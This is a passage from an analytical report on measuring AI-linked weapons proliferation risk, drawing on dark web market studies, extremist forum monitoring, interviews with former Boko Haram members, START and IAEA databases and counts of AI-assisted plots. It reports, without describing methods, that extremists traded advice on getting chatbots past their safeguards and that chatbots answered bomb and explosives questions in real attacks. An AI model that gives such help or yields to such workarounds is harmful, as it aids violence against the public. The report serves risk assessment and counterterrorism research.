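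An independent body could also plant test accounts that imitate several kinds of offender and publish the share the company catches, without revealing the prompts. A fall in confirmed cases would be more reassuring if the company still caught the same share of test accounts.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised to include "relevant data", according to Bot Mutiny, but has not said whether it will give separate figures for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If it does, readers will be able to compare two periods after the first update, provided that OpenAI keeps its definitions the same or explains any changes.

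## Dark web markets and extremist forums

AI companies see only the requests that people send to their own models, but someone who wants a weapon may also try to buy materials from a stranger or discuss the idea with people who share their cause. These activities are evidence of different things, though commentators often treat both as one "dark web" signal. An offer to sell a toxin concerns supply and belongs to the materials stage of the path to a weapon. A conversation about making or using one concerns interest and belongs to the intent and knowledge stages. Either can increase without the other, because fraudsters can advertise toxins that do not exist, and a forum can attract more people who want a weapon even if nobody is selling one.

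### What a listing can turn out to be

A listing shows only that someone has written an advertisement. The seller may own the goods, may plan to take the money and send nothing, or may be a police officer waiting for buyers.

Two American prosecutions show that a dark web toxin seller can be genuine or part of a sting. According to the US Department of Justice, Jesse Korff of Florida pleaded guilty to making the plant toxin abrin and selling it through a dark web market, and a federal court sentenced him to 110 months in prison in 2015. Cheng Le of New York tried to buy ricin from a dark web contact who was an undercover FBI employee. He received a 16-year sentence, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Le* (2018). Le contacted the supposed seller by private message, so software that copied only public listings would have missed it.

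These cases show that both real toxins and undercover police have been present on dark web markets, but prosecutions cannot show how common either is. Undercover operations will be overrepresented in prosecutions because police know about every deal they took part in. Frauds will be almost absent because a person who paid for a toxin and received nothing is unlikely to report it to the authorities. Both cases also predate modern chatbots, and a similar listing today would not reveal whether the seller or buyer had used one.

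Two more reported cases of genuine goods involve conventional weapons. Prospect's *Connect, buy now, fire* describes a teenager who planned to attack a college in Newcastle with a pistol and ammunition that he had reportedly bought on the dark web. The gunman in the 2016 Munich shooting also used a weapon bought there, according to the World Economic Forum's *The dark web, the sale of illegal weapons* (2018).

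### RAND Europe's study of the arms trade

RAND Europe and the University of Manchester carried out the first empirical study of the scale of arms trafficking on the dark web. It covers firearms, ammunition, explosives and related digital products, so its figures do not measure the supply of weapons of mass destruction. The method could be adapted to chemical, biological or radiological materials, but the same problems would arise.

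The researchers focused on cryptomarkets, which are dark web sites where many sellers trade and administrators take a commission. Their software moved automatically through a market's pages and copied details such as prices, descriptions and customer feedback into a database. Giacomo Persi Paoli, one of the researchers, describes the work in a paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2018). The total number of listings comes from the University of Manchester's *Study finds that US weapons are main source of illegal arms*.

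| Stage of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| English- and French-language cryptomarkets operating at the time | 24 |
| Markets the researchers could enter | 18 |
| Markets in the final analysis | 12 |
| Listings on those 12 markets | 167,693 |
| Listings related to arms | 811 |
| Listings for firearms | 339 |
| Firearms listings with evidence of a sale | 46 |

About one listing in 207 concerned arms, and only 14% of the firearms listings had evidence of a sale. A monitor who counted advertisements would therefore mostly be counting offers with no apparent buyer. The researchers estimated that the arms trade on the 12 markets was worth about $80,000 a month in total. Persi Paoli told VICE that it was "big enough to generate a lot of noise".

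Even the evidence of sales is indirect. The researchers could not see payments, so they counted each piece of customer feedback as a sale. This count misses sales for which buyers left no feedback and includes any reviews that sellers invented. Both errors can change over time. If sellers started using AI to write convincing reviews, for example, the count would rise even if actual sales did not.

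The study also left out single-vendor shops, which are sites that one seller runs independently of a marketplace. These shops don't publish enough information for researchers to estimate sales. Some sellers use both marketplaces and their own shops, and a seller who moved entirely to a private shop would disappear from the data while still in business. The software also could not collect images, so the researchers could not check descriptions against photographs.

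Scams affect every number in the study. Persi Paoli writes that researchers could not determine with certainty whether a seller was genuine, a scammer or a police officer, and that the results probably include listings with no real seller. The World Economic Forum adds that the extent of scamming is hard to establish. This is worse for an indicator of proliferation than a simple overcount, because a new police operation or fraud could look like an increase in supply.

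As with chatbot users, there can be more accounts than people. UNODA mentions 60 vendor accounts, while VICE reports 52 unique vendors, probably because some people had accounts on more than one market.

### Adapting the method to dangerous materials

A count of chemical, biological or radiological listings would be much smaller than a count of arms listings, and therefore much easier to distort. If such listings were a hundredth as common, a crawl of the same size would find about eight. Chance alone would typically move that count by about three, and a single fraudster could quickly double it by posting eight fake listings.

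With so few listings, investigators would do better to examine each one. They could check whether the same text had appeared before, whether the seller had made other sales, and whether several supposed sellers were the same person. Police can also make a test purchase. Investigators would learn more about supply from one purchase tested in a laboratory than from a year of listing counts, although the public might not learn the result until a trial.

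Analysts should count digital products separately from materials. Digital products made up 27% of the arms-related listings in RAND Europe's study, and many were manuals, according to the World Economic Forum. A chatbot may offer the same knowledge as a manual for less money. If chatbots drew customers away from manual sellers, sales of manuals could fall while the number of people looking for instructions stayed the same or grew. A market indicator that combined manuals with materials could then wrongly show a declining threat.

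Identifying a trend also requires repeated measurements. RAND Europe collected its data in a single week, from 19 to 25 September 2016, and called for continuous monitoring so that later analysts could study trends. *Illicit firearms and other weapons on darknet markets* (Broadhurst, Foye and colleagues, 2021) reports a later snapshot, which included single-vendor shops as well as cryptomarkets. Differences between the two could therefore reflect changes in the trade or in the kinds of site searched. To build a useful series, researchers would need to crawl the same kinds of site at regular intervals, report how many they failed to enter, and record every closure.

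### Where extremists talk

Much extremist discussion takes place in far more public places than dark web markets. The Atlantic Council's *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* explains that people once had to look for terrorist propaganda on dark web sites or niche forums, but groups can now reach them through easily accessible platforms. AfriPost's *Boko Haram uses TikTok, deploys drones for surveillance* (2025) reports that Bulama Bukarti, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, said in April 2025 that members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria, were holding live sessions on TikTok in Hausa. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *25 years after 9/11, al-Qaeda remains perennially online* (2026) describes a decentralised network spread across platforms and messaging services.

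Dark web sites may have tiny audiences by comparison. In November 2026, supporters of Islamic State launched the current version of a dark web social network. It had only a few dozen users when researchers assessed it, according to the Ukrainian news site UA.News, citing the Jerusalem Post. The same article cites a 2024 study of a jihadist dark web forum where the main topics were recruitment and propaganda. A monitor who studied only the dark web could miss most of the conversation, and most of what they found would be unrelated to making weapons.

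### How monitors turn posts into a count

A project first has to decide which platforms, languages and movements to cover, and whether to include ordinary forums for comparison. These choices strongly influence the result. For example, a list built from channels that have already discussed poisons will make such talk look more common than it is. The project should also record which sources it tried and failed to access.

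Monitors can use software to copy posts from public channels, but a researcher usually has to gain admission to a closed group, which raises legal and ethical questions and puts the researcher at some risk. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms deal with terrorist content, entered a technical forum that supports Islamic State. Members there exchanged advice on using AI and on getting information about weapons from it despite its safeguards, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek summary of reporting by Al Jazeera. The summary discusses weapons in general and does not mention WMD.

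The next step is to remove duplicates. If 40 channels forward one message about a toxin, there are 40 posts but only one author. Analysts should keep both counts, since the number of posts measures the size of the audience and the number of authors measures how many people are contributing. Software can easily find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the text or image. Near copies are harder to find, and AI has made them easy to produce. Tech Against Terrorism found that extremists use AI to translate propaganda and to generate variants that evade the fingerprint databases platforms share. These variants could also evade a researcher's duplicate check, causing one author to be counted as several.

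The remaining posts need two labels, one for topic and one for intent. A post about ricin might be a news report, a joke, a conspiracy theory, a wish that someone would use it, or a question from a person trying to make it. A keyword search groups all five together. A language model can sort them more accurately by using the surrounding conversation, but it will still make mistakes with irony, slang and code words. Replacing the model partway through a data series could also change the count, just as new screening software changes the number of flagged DNA orders.

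Human reviewers should therefore check the posts that the software marks as serious, along with a random sample of those it dismisses. Without the second group, nobody can tell how much the software misses. Reviewers also disagree about intent, and a simple percentage can hide this when serious posts are rare. Suppose that two people read the same 1,000 posts and each marks 20 as showing real intent, but only ten posts appear on both lists. They agree about 980 posts, or 98%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

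*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, 0.98, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer dismisses 98% of posts, so *pₑ* is 0.98² + 0.02², or about 0.961. Kappa is therefore 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Each reviewer dismisses half the posts the other considers serious. A monthly rise from ten serious posts to 15 would mean little unless the same people had applied the same written rules in both months.

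### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed recent evidence on terrorists' use of AI comes from interviews rather than monitoring. For a report published in 2026, Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her findings in detail. Former members said the factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives and review operations afterwards. Foreign jihadists came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions then set up specialist AI units. Lower-ranking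 fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of an AI unit, who asked a chatbot and sent back the answers.

All of this use concerned conventional weapons. Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich, who calls this a warning to take seriously the risk that terrorists will seek AI help with chemical and biological weapons. The former members' accounts are evidence of past interest among some members, but they do not show that either faction asked a chatbot for such help.

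The testimony has serious limits. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times reviewed the 93-page report and noted that many of its central claims could not be independently verified. The report contains no forensic evidence or platform records linking the group to the chatbots, according to the newspaper's article *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. Juelich cautions that she documents former members' belief that AI made them more effective, and cannot determine whether it did.

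Some of the accounts give reasons to doubt that belief. One former member told her, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on", according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Others said chatbots sometimes refused, although trained users could get round this. In one ISWAP project, fighters used AI to help copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that they could cross trenches. The Decoder reports that 18 of them died in training and eight made the jump.

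The interviews are nevertheless stronger evidence than a similar number of anonymous posts. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and met her sources face to face. She interviewed people from two rival factions, and people from both described specialist units and outside trainers. Agreement between rivals is harder to dismiss than agreement within one faction, where people may have repeated the same stories to each other. For that reason, the 27 interviewees cannot all be counted as independent witnesses.

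Her findings also expose a weakness in online monitoring. Researchers had previously studied such groups' use of AI mainly through traces in internet forums and Telegram groups, and concluded that it was largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. An article published after April 2025 by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology described AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication". If the former members are telling the truth, both factions were by then using AI in a much more organised way.

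One explanation is that extremist groups need an audience for propaganda and secrecy for attack planning, so a researcher who watches public channels will find far more propaganda whatever the groups are doing in private. The share of AI-related posts that concern weapons is therefore a poor estimate of the share of AI use that concerns weapons.

### Other research on extremists and AI

GNET has also published *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), which discusses an alleged ricin plot in India. The main suspect reportedly used search engines and at least one chatbot for research. Police stopped the plot in November 2025, before he had produced the toxin. The evidence of his AI use comes from an investigation of one suspect, so it cannot show how many people on extremist forums have similar plans.

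Tech Against Terrorism has collected more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist spaces, which Alexe describes as evidence mainly of propaganda. Without a count of all extremist content for comparison, the collection cannot show what share AI produced. It also cannot show how often extremists asked AI for help in private, since it contains only what they chose to share.

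The table separates the recent evidence by the kind of weapon involved.

| Work | Evidence | Weapons concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Juelich's Cambridge study | Interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members | Conventional; some members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons |
| Alexe on the plot in India | A published assessment of the investigation | WMD (a toxin) |
| Tech Against Terrorism's collection | More than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content | Mainly propaganda |
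| Tech Against Terrorism's forum research | Discussions in a forum that supports Islamic State | Weapons in general |
| NDTV's *Al-Qaida And ISIS Are Using AI Very Differently* | Propaganda, guides and strategic writings | None specified; covers propaganda, recruitment, security and planning |
| DW on a school stabbing in Finland | The attacker's use of ChatGPT to help write a manifesto | Conventional |

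Most of this research shows extremists using AI to do familiar things more easily. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI was more likely to improve groups' existing capabilities than to produce new weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and says many claims about AI and terrorism rest on speculative worst cases.

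That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on conventional attacks, but it provides limited reassurance about WMD. Boko Haram already had weapons and bomb makers when it started using chatbots, so its members could test the advice. A group with no laboratory could not test advice about a pathogen. Its early research might also leave none of the traces these studies collect.

### Why the volume of talk is unreliable

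Extremists have several reasons to exaggerate, so their statements are weak evidence of capability. A group that threatens to use a biological weapon may attract recruits and frighten its enemies without having one. Others post hoaxes for amusement. Official publications can also be an unreliable guide to a group's settled policy. In June 2025, a magazine published by Islamic State's Afghan affiliate presented learning about AI as a religious duty for every Muslim. According to NDTV, the publisher withdrew that label within months, after other jihadists ridiculed it.

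Observers can also change the activity they measure. Police officers, journalists and researchers join extremist groups under false identities, and some have to post to remain credible. On a site with 40 users, five such observers would make up an eighth of the membership. If one of them asked a leading question about poisons, the replies could look like a spontaneous rise in interest.

News coverage can increase mentions of chatbots and toxins on forums, as it can increase requests to chatbots. Analysts can check for this by running the same search on forums unrelated to extremism, such as those about gaming or technology. If mentions triple on both kinds of forum, the news is the likely cause, but a rise only on extremist forums deserves a closer look. The comparison works better for casual mentions than for detailed questions, which may be too rare on either kind of forum.

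Closures can make online activity appear to fall and then rise when it hasn't changed. Lucas Webber of Tech Against Terrorism told the Jerusalem Post that stronger enforcement since 2024, including tighter restrictions on Telegram, had pushed Islamic State supporters towards encrypted platforms and their own websites. A monitor who kept watching the old channels would see activity decline, then jump once they found the new site and added it to the collection, even if the same people were saying the same things throughout. Analysts can reduce this error by recording when each source entered and left the collection, and calculating a separate trend for sources present in both periods. That trend would still miss people who moved somewhere the monitor never found.

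A monitoring project that reads only English could miss most of what is said on Islamic State supporters' new network, where Arabic predominates, and in Boko Haram's live sessions, which were in Hausa. Machine translation lets a project cover more languages, but a classifier trained on English examples may not recognise local slang, and monitors have to record live speech before they can search it.

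Careful people are the hardest to observe because they may not post at all. They can ask a trusted contact, work in a closed group, or use a chatbot. Boko Haram's system of passing questions up to a specialist unit would leave nothing for a forum monitor to collect. Alexe warns that early research may move into encrypted applications or models that run on a user's own computer. AI could weaken forum monitoring because a novice who would once have asked strangers a technical question, and perhaps alarmed one of them, can now ask a chatbot. Fewer technical questions on forums could mean that interest in weapons has fallen, or that chatbots have improved and people ask them instead.

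### When a change in the talk is informative

A change in the questions forum users ask may reveal more than a change in the number of posts. Vague threats require no knowledge and can continue for years without anyone acting on them. Someone who starts asking why a particular step failed, or how to replace a missing piece of equipment, may have begun physical work. Analysts could grade posts on a four-level scale: mentioning a weapon, wanting one, asking a practical question, and describing work already done. They could then track how many users reach each level and whether the same users move up the scale.

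Specific questions don't prove that there is a plot, because a fantasist with no technical knowledge can sound competent by copying from a chatbot. Answers to follow-up questions are harder to fake. Someone who is doing the work will report unexpected results and respond to corrections, while someone who pasted in a convincing paragraph may be unable to explain it.

The same shift in several independent sources would be stronger evidence. Suppose three forums each show a harmless rise in technical questions in one month out of ten. All three would rise in the same month only once in 1,000 months if the rises were independent, but could do so as often as once in ten months if a single news story drove them all. Shared members would have a similar effect. Analysts therefore need to check for copied text, common authors and recent publicity before treating the forums as independent sources.

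A forum post is stronger evidence when a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory purchase, supports it, because someone who posts as a joke is unlikely to buy laboratory supplies as well. If a DNA supplier refused an order from a person who had asked related questions online, the two facts together would justify an investigation, though either alone might not. To connect them, authorities must identify the post's author, which they can seldom do for an anonymous account without a court order or help from the platform.

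Analysts could test whether such shifts predict plots by fixing their grading rules, applying them to old posts without knowing when plots occurred, and then checking whether scores rose before the plots. A few successes could easily be luck. If a score is high in one month out of five, it will be high before at least two of three unrelated plots about 10% of the time. An analyst who tried ten independent keyword lists would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that performed this well by accident. That list would need to succeed again on plots the analyst had not used to choose it.

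RAND Europe's crawl and the Cambridge interviews cannot provide this test because neither produced a regular series of data on WMD-related discussion to compare with later plots. The crawl recorded one week of arms sales, and the interviews recorded what people remembered about a few years of conventional warfare. Until someone publishes a series that passes such a test, a rise in forum talk is a reason to look for other evidence but a poor basis for estimating how many attacks will follow.

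## Records of plots, attacks and trafficking

A foiled plot, an attack or a seizure of radioactive material is stronger evidence of danger than a forum post, because investigators have usually established who did what and how far they got. Records of such events are the closest we have to ground truth about proliferation, but they are lagging indicators, and important details may emerge only at trial.

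### The START databases

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, keeps public records of attempts by non-state actors to obtain or use CBRN weapons. Binder (2025) describes its three databases in *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*.

| Database | What START includes | Period | Entries |
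|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Attacks and plots with a known or suspected ideological motive, including failed and abandoned plots | 1990 to June 2024 | 593 events |
| Actors | Identified individuals who used or tried to use CBRN weapons, whether for ideological or criminal reasons | 1932–2024 | 541 people |
| Criminal events | Attacks and plots with a purely criminal motive | Mainly 2014–2023 | 71 events |

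START's researchers use only public sources, such as news reports and court records, so they could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 people. The United States accounts for 35% of the actors and 62% of the criminal events, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts.

Of the 593 ideological events, 77% involved chemical agents, 22% biological agents, 10% radiological material and 3% nuclear material (some plotters considered more than one). Only 284 events reached the stage of an attack or attempted attack, and 28 of those used a biological agent. START has recorded no non-toxin biological attack since 2011 and no radiological attack since 2009. In at least 65 of the 284 events, or 23%, the agent killed someone. (Binder gives 31.3%, which doesn't match his own counts.) The known death toll over 35 years is 546.

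The totals depend heavily on what researchers include. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an earlier version of START's event database contained about 400 chemical incidents between 1990 and 2020, roughly half of which involved actual use of an agent. A study of another database, which covers 1970 to 2015 and includes only actual uses, counted 292 incidents. An analyst who switched from one source to the other could mistake the difference in inclusion rules for a change in terrorist activity.

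START's rule that events must have an ideological motive also has a large effect. Its main event database leaves out four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012 because the motives were clearly criminal. The toxin sales that US prosecutors traced to a dark web market would raise the same question of motive. Criminals can also be more lethal than terrorists. Twelve individuals in the actor database each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and all 12 had criminal motives. Binder knows of only one who had an advanced education. People with little training could evidently kill with these agents long before chatbots existed, so a poisoner's lack of a science degree is not in itself evidence of AI uplift.

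### Why the recorded decline is hard to interpret

Ideological events rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events was 2017, and every attack recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

A few groups account for most of the peaks. Aum Shinrikyo was responsible for the one in the early 1990s, al-Qa'ida in Iraq for another in 2007, and Islamic State for the last, from 2014 to 2017. Chinese government reporting caused another peak in 1998, when the authorities attributed 22 events to one group. They reported only two others from 1990 to 2024.

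The number of foiled plots also depends partly on police work. Binder finds that the number of abandoned and interdicted plots seems to rise and fall with enforcement, and that it lagged the growth and collapse of Islamic State's attacks by one to two years. If police work harder and catch more plotters, the database will show more plots even if the number of plotters hasn't changed.

Plotters can also drop out of the CBRN record by switching to conventional weapons. Of 32 plots that START knows the participants abandoned, 12 led to a conventional plot. AI could make such switches more or less common. A chatbot might keep a chemical plot going by solving a technical problem, or it might lead the plotter to return to explosives by explaining how difficult the work is.

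Recent totals are probably too low, because some cases become public years later. START's researchers had to search back to January 2000 for events that they had missed or that had since come to light. Their data end in June 2024, before the attacks and arrests of 2025 and 2026 in which investigators found evidence of chatbot use. The decline therefore provides a baseline from before those cases but no evidence about the effects of newer models. The National Academies saw no sign that the threat of chemical terrorism was disappearing, despite rises and falls in the number of incidents.

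### Plots that involved generative AI

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, published a more recent count on 28 October 2026. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and then analyses twelve violent plots. The introduction does not explain the difference, so "at least eleven" is the safer figure to cite.

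The researchers studied AI's role in preparing attacks and excluded its widespread use for propaganda. When introducing the dataset, they mentioned biological weapons only as a subject of earlier research and identified none of the plots as a WMD case, so the total should not be read as a count of WMD plots.

Tech Against Terrorism has a higher count. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the organisation had identified 30 AI-assisted cases, in which more than 70 people died in total. The organisation's list extends beyond ICCT's region and includes the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

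Those 70 people died in cases where someone had used AI, but the AI use did not necessarily cause their deaths. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) says that Indian investigators accuse one member of the Red Fort group of using ChatGPT to research rocket-borne explosives, but the bomb that killed people was in a car. The accused man also learned from YouTube, so his rocket research did not depend on a chatbot alone.

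Counts of AI-assisted plots also lack a denominator. Suppose police in a region uncover 20 plots every year, and the share of suspects who use chatbots in daily life rises from 20% to 60%. The number of plots with chatbot evidence could then rise from four to 12 even if AI helped no one. The count would rise similarly if police started searching chat histories routinely. To correct for both effects, researchers would need to record every plot in the region, state whether police examined the suspect's chat history, and compare the plots that involved AI with those that did not.

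### WMD plots with evidence of AI use

The alleged ricin plot in India that Alexe described is the clearest WMD case of 2025 or 2026 with reported AI use. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged three men over it. According to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, the agency alleges that they worked for foreign handlers linked to Islamic State, and that the main suspect, a doctor, had turned his home into a secret laboratory. Even with a medical degree, outside backing and the chatbot, he had produced no toxin when he was arrested.

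The Indian suspect's failure to produce a weapon was typical. GNET cites an Indian assessment that counted more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made crude preparations. The suspect may have got as far as he did without help from AI.

A French case involves both AI and a toxin, with no reported connection between them. In May 2026, police arrested a man suspected of planning to attack the Louvre and Jewish residents of Paris. Linternaute's *Attentat islamiste déjoué au Louvre*, which draws on reporting by Le Monde, says that he mentioned making ricin in a message to a contact and asked ChatGPT how to make a bomb. He denies the accusations. The AFP report in Imaz Press' *Un Tunisien écroué en France, soupçonné de fomenter un projet d'attaque jihadiste* mentions the ChatGPT question but not the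 ricin. A researcher compiling a database from news reports could classify the plot as conventional or as partly chemical and biological, depending on which article they read.

Early reports can also be wrong or unprovable. In 2025 police in North Carolina accused a woman of trying to poison her husband after asking ChatGPT about drugs and plant toxins, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband, lawsuit against OpenAI*. The husband has since sued OpenAI. A list compiled from 2025 headlines might still include the case as a confirmed AI-assisted poisoning, though it was never a WMD plot.

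The best-documented American cases concern explosives. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) covers two of them.

| Case | Weapon | Reported use of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives | ChatGPT questions about explosives and ammunition | Vehicle exploded outside a hotel |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Explosives | Chatbot research on explosives | Bomber died; four people injured |
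| New Delhi, November 2025 | Explosives | ChatGPT research on rocket-borne explosives by one of the accused | Car bomb killed at least a dozen people |
| India, November 2025 | Ricin | Chatbot research by the main suspect | Arrests before production |
| Paris, May 2026 | Explosives; ricin mentioned separately | ChatGPT questions about bombs | Arrest; suspect denies the plot |

To show that AI's help mattered, investigators would have to establish that the person asked a relevant question, received a correct answer, acted on it, and would otherwise have failed or taken longer. A chat history can establish the first, experts can check the second, and physical evidence may settle the third. The fourth is the hardest to establish because nobody can rerun the plot without the chatbot. The public accounts of these five cases provide good evidence of AI use, but they do not establish that any of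 the plots depended on it.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, wrote in 2025 that AI's contribution to attack planning "may be incremental rather than dramatic". Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* reports that he also considered the threat theoretical without more evidence of use in practice. The documented bombings now provide such evidence. His argument that a chemical or biological attacker would also need expertise, practical skill and access to a laboratory has held up better.

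The public record appears to contain no completed WMD attack in which AI demonstrably helped, though it omits attempts that only AI companies know about. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen. In December 2026, Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, wrote in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that known cases had not reached a catastrophic level.

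### The nuclear trafficking database

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that monitors civilian nuclear activity, has a much longer series. Its Incident and Trafficking Database covers incidents since 1993 in which nuclear or other radioactive material fell outside official control. States report incidents voluntarily. These include theft and smuggling as well as lost equipment and improper disposal, and many have nothing to do with weapons.

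The 2024 figures come from the IAEA (2025), the 2023 figures from Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reports 4243 nuclear trafficking incidents since 1993*, and the cumulative figures from Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026).

| Period | Incidents | Likely trafficking or malicious use | Intent undetermined | Likely unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
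| 2023 | 168 | 6 | 10 | 152 |
| 2024 | 147 | 3 | 21 | 123 |
| 1993–2025 | 4,626 | 359 (8%) | 24% | 68% |

The headline total is therefore a poor measure of smuggling. Even thefts may not be attempts to obtain radioactive material. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, more than half of them during authorised transport, when a thief may steal a van without knowing that it contains a radioactive source.

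Incidents that likely involved trafficking or malicious use fell from six in 2023 to three in 2024, but the fall could easily be chance. If each of the nine incidents was equally likely to occur in either year, 2024 would have three or fewer about a quarter of the time. The undetermined incidents create even more doubt, because if all of them involved trafficking or malicious use, the total would have risen from 16 to 24.

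According to the dataset page for the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, the undetermined group contains incidents for which the state's report gives too little information to judge intent. If a country wrote fuller reports, some incidents would move from that group to the trafficking group, even if smuggling had not changed.

The database has 145 member countries, according to Physics Today, but only 31 reported incidents in 2023. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives a figure of 36 countries for 2019. A country that reports nothing may have lost nothing, failed to notice a loss or chosen not to disclose it. Reports rose for roughly the first 15 years of the series and have fluctuated since 2007. Wider membership, better detectors and more smuggling could each have caused the early rise.

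Late reports can also raise the counts for earlier years. The IAEA's cumulative total rose by 383, from 4,243 at the end of 2023 to 4,626 at the end of 2025. The IAEA had counted 147 incidents for 2024, which leaves 236. Either 2025 had an unusually high number of incidents or states added older ones to the record, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

More than three decades of data have not produced a clear measure of nuclear smuggling. A new dataset of AI-related plots would have the same problems, and it would also be hard to establish what AI contributed. The IAEA figures are also a poor test of AI's effect on nuclear proliferation, because a chatbot does not supply fissile material. A lasting rise in thefts by people who knew what they were taking would be worrying whether or not they had used AI.

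### Export refusals and procurement investigations

State weapons programmes mostly leave a different kind of record, the refused export licence. START excludes states, and a government is more likely to buy equipment through a front company than to steal it. Companies need a licence to export many goods that could be used in weapons. A refusal shows that officials distrusted the buyer or the stated purpose, and the application shows what the buyer lacked. Governments in the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological goods, share information about refusals with one another but generally keep it confidential.

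Procurement investigations can reveal more than individual refusals because investigators trace payments, shipments and intermediaries, and can find a pattern across several innocent-looking purchases. A UN panel published such findings on North Korea until 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The absence of panel reports since then is not evidence that North Korea has bought less.

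The number of refusals also rises when governments add goods to their control lists or exporters submit more applications. It may fall because a state has abandoned its programme, found a less careful supplier or learned to make a controlled component itself, possibly with AI's help. The kinds of goods a state seeks are therefore more informative than the number of refusals. If a state known to lack a component stopped trying to import it but kept buying everything else, analysts would have good reason to ask how it had solved the problem.

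### The small-numbers problem

Even perfect records would reveal a change slowly, because WMD plots are so rare. START has recorded no more than ten ideological events in any year since 2017. If the long-run share of 22% still holds, about two a year would involve biological agents. When events happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* events in one year:

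*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

The table compares an average of two plots a year with a true doubling to four.

| Plots in the year | Chance if the average is two | Chance if the average is four |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 68% | 24% |
| Three | 18% | 20% |
| Four or more | 14% | 57% |

If plots averaged two a year, four or more would occur by chance in about one year in seven. Over ten years with no change in the average, there is a 79% chance of at least one such year, and commentators would probably look for an explanation. If the average had doubled to four, almost one year in four would still have two plots or fewer and look normal.

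Combining several years of records makes a change in the rate easier to detect, but takes time. Suppose analysts want no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. Over five years they would expect ten plots at the old rate, and would need to see at least 16 to conclude that the rate had risen. If the rate had doubled at the start of that period, they would have about an 84% chance of seeing that many. After three years, the chance of detecting the doubling would be only 65%.

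These calculations are optimistic because they assume that analysts know the old rate exactly and that plots are independent. START's peaks show that one group can produce many events. Suppose every active group attempts two plots and an average of one group becomes active each year. The expected number of plots is still two, but the chance of four or more rises from 14% to 26%, because two active groups are enough to produce four plots. Counting groups as well as plots would keep analysts from mistaking one persistent cell for a trend.

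Researchers could count more cases by including hoaxes, vague threats and attempts to buy materials. The count would then cover less serious behaviour, include more false positives and depend more on police effort. Covering more countries would also add cases, but differences in courts and press freedom would make the figures harder to compare.

Studying each plot in more depth is probably a better use of effort. Binder argues that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. For AI, the most useful details would be the plotter's training, the model used and its safeguards, the questions asked, the quality of the answers and how far the work got. Courts may already hold much of this evidence. More than 40 ricin cases have caused no mass casualties. If an untrained person made an effective weapon by following a chatbot's corrections,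 that single case would be more significant than an increase from two crude plots a year to four.

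## Turning indicators into a probability

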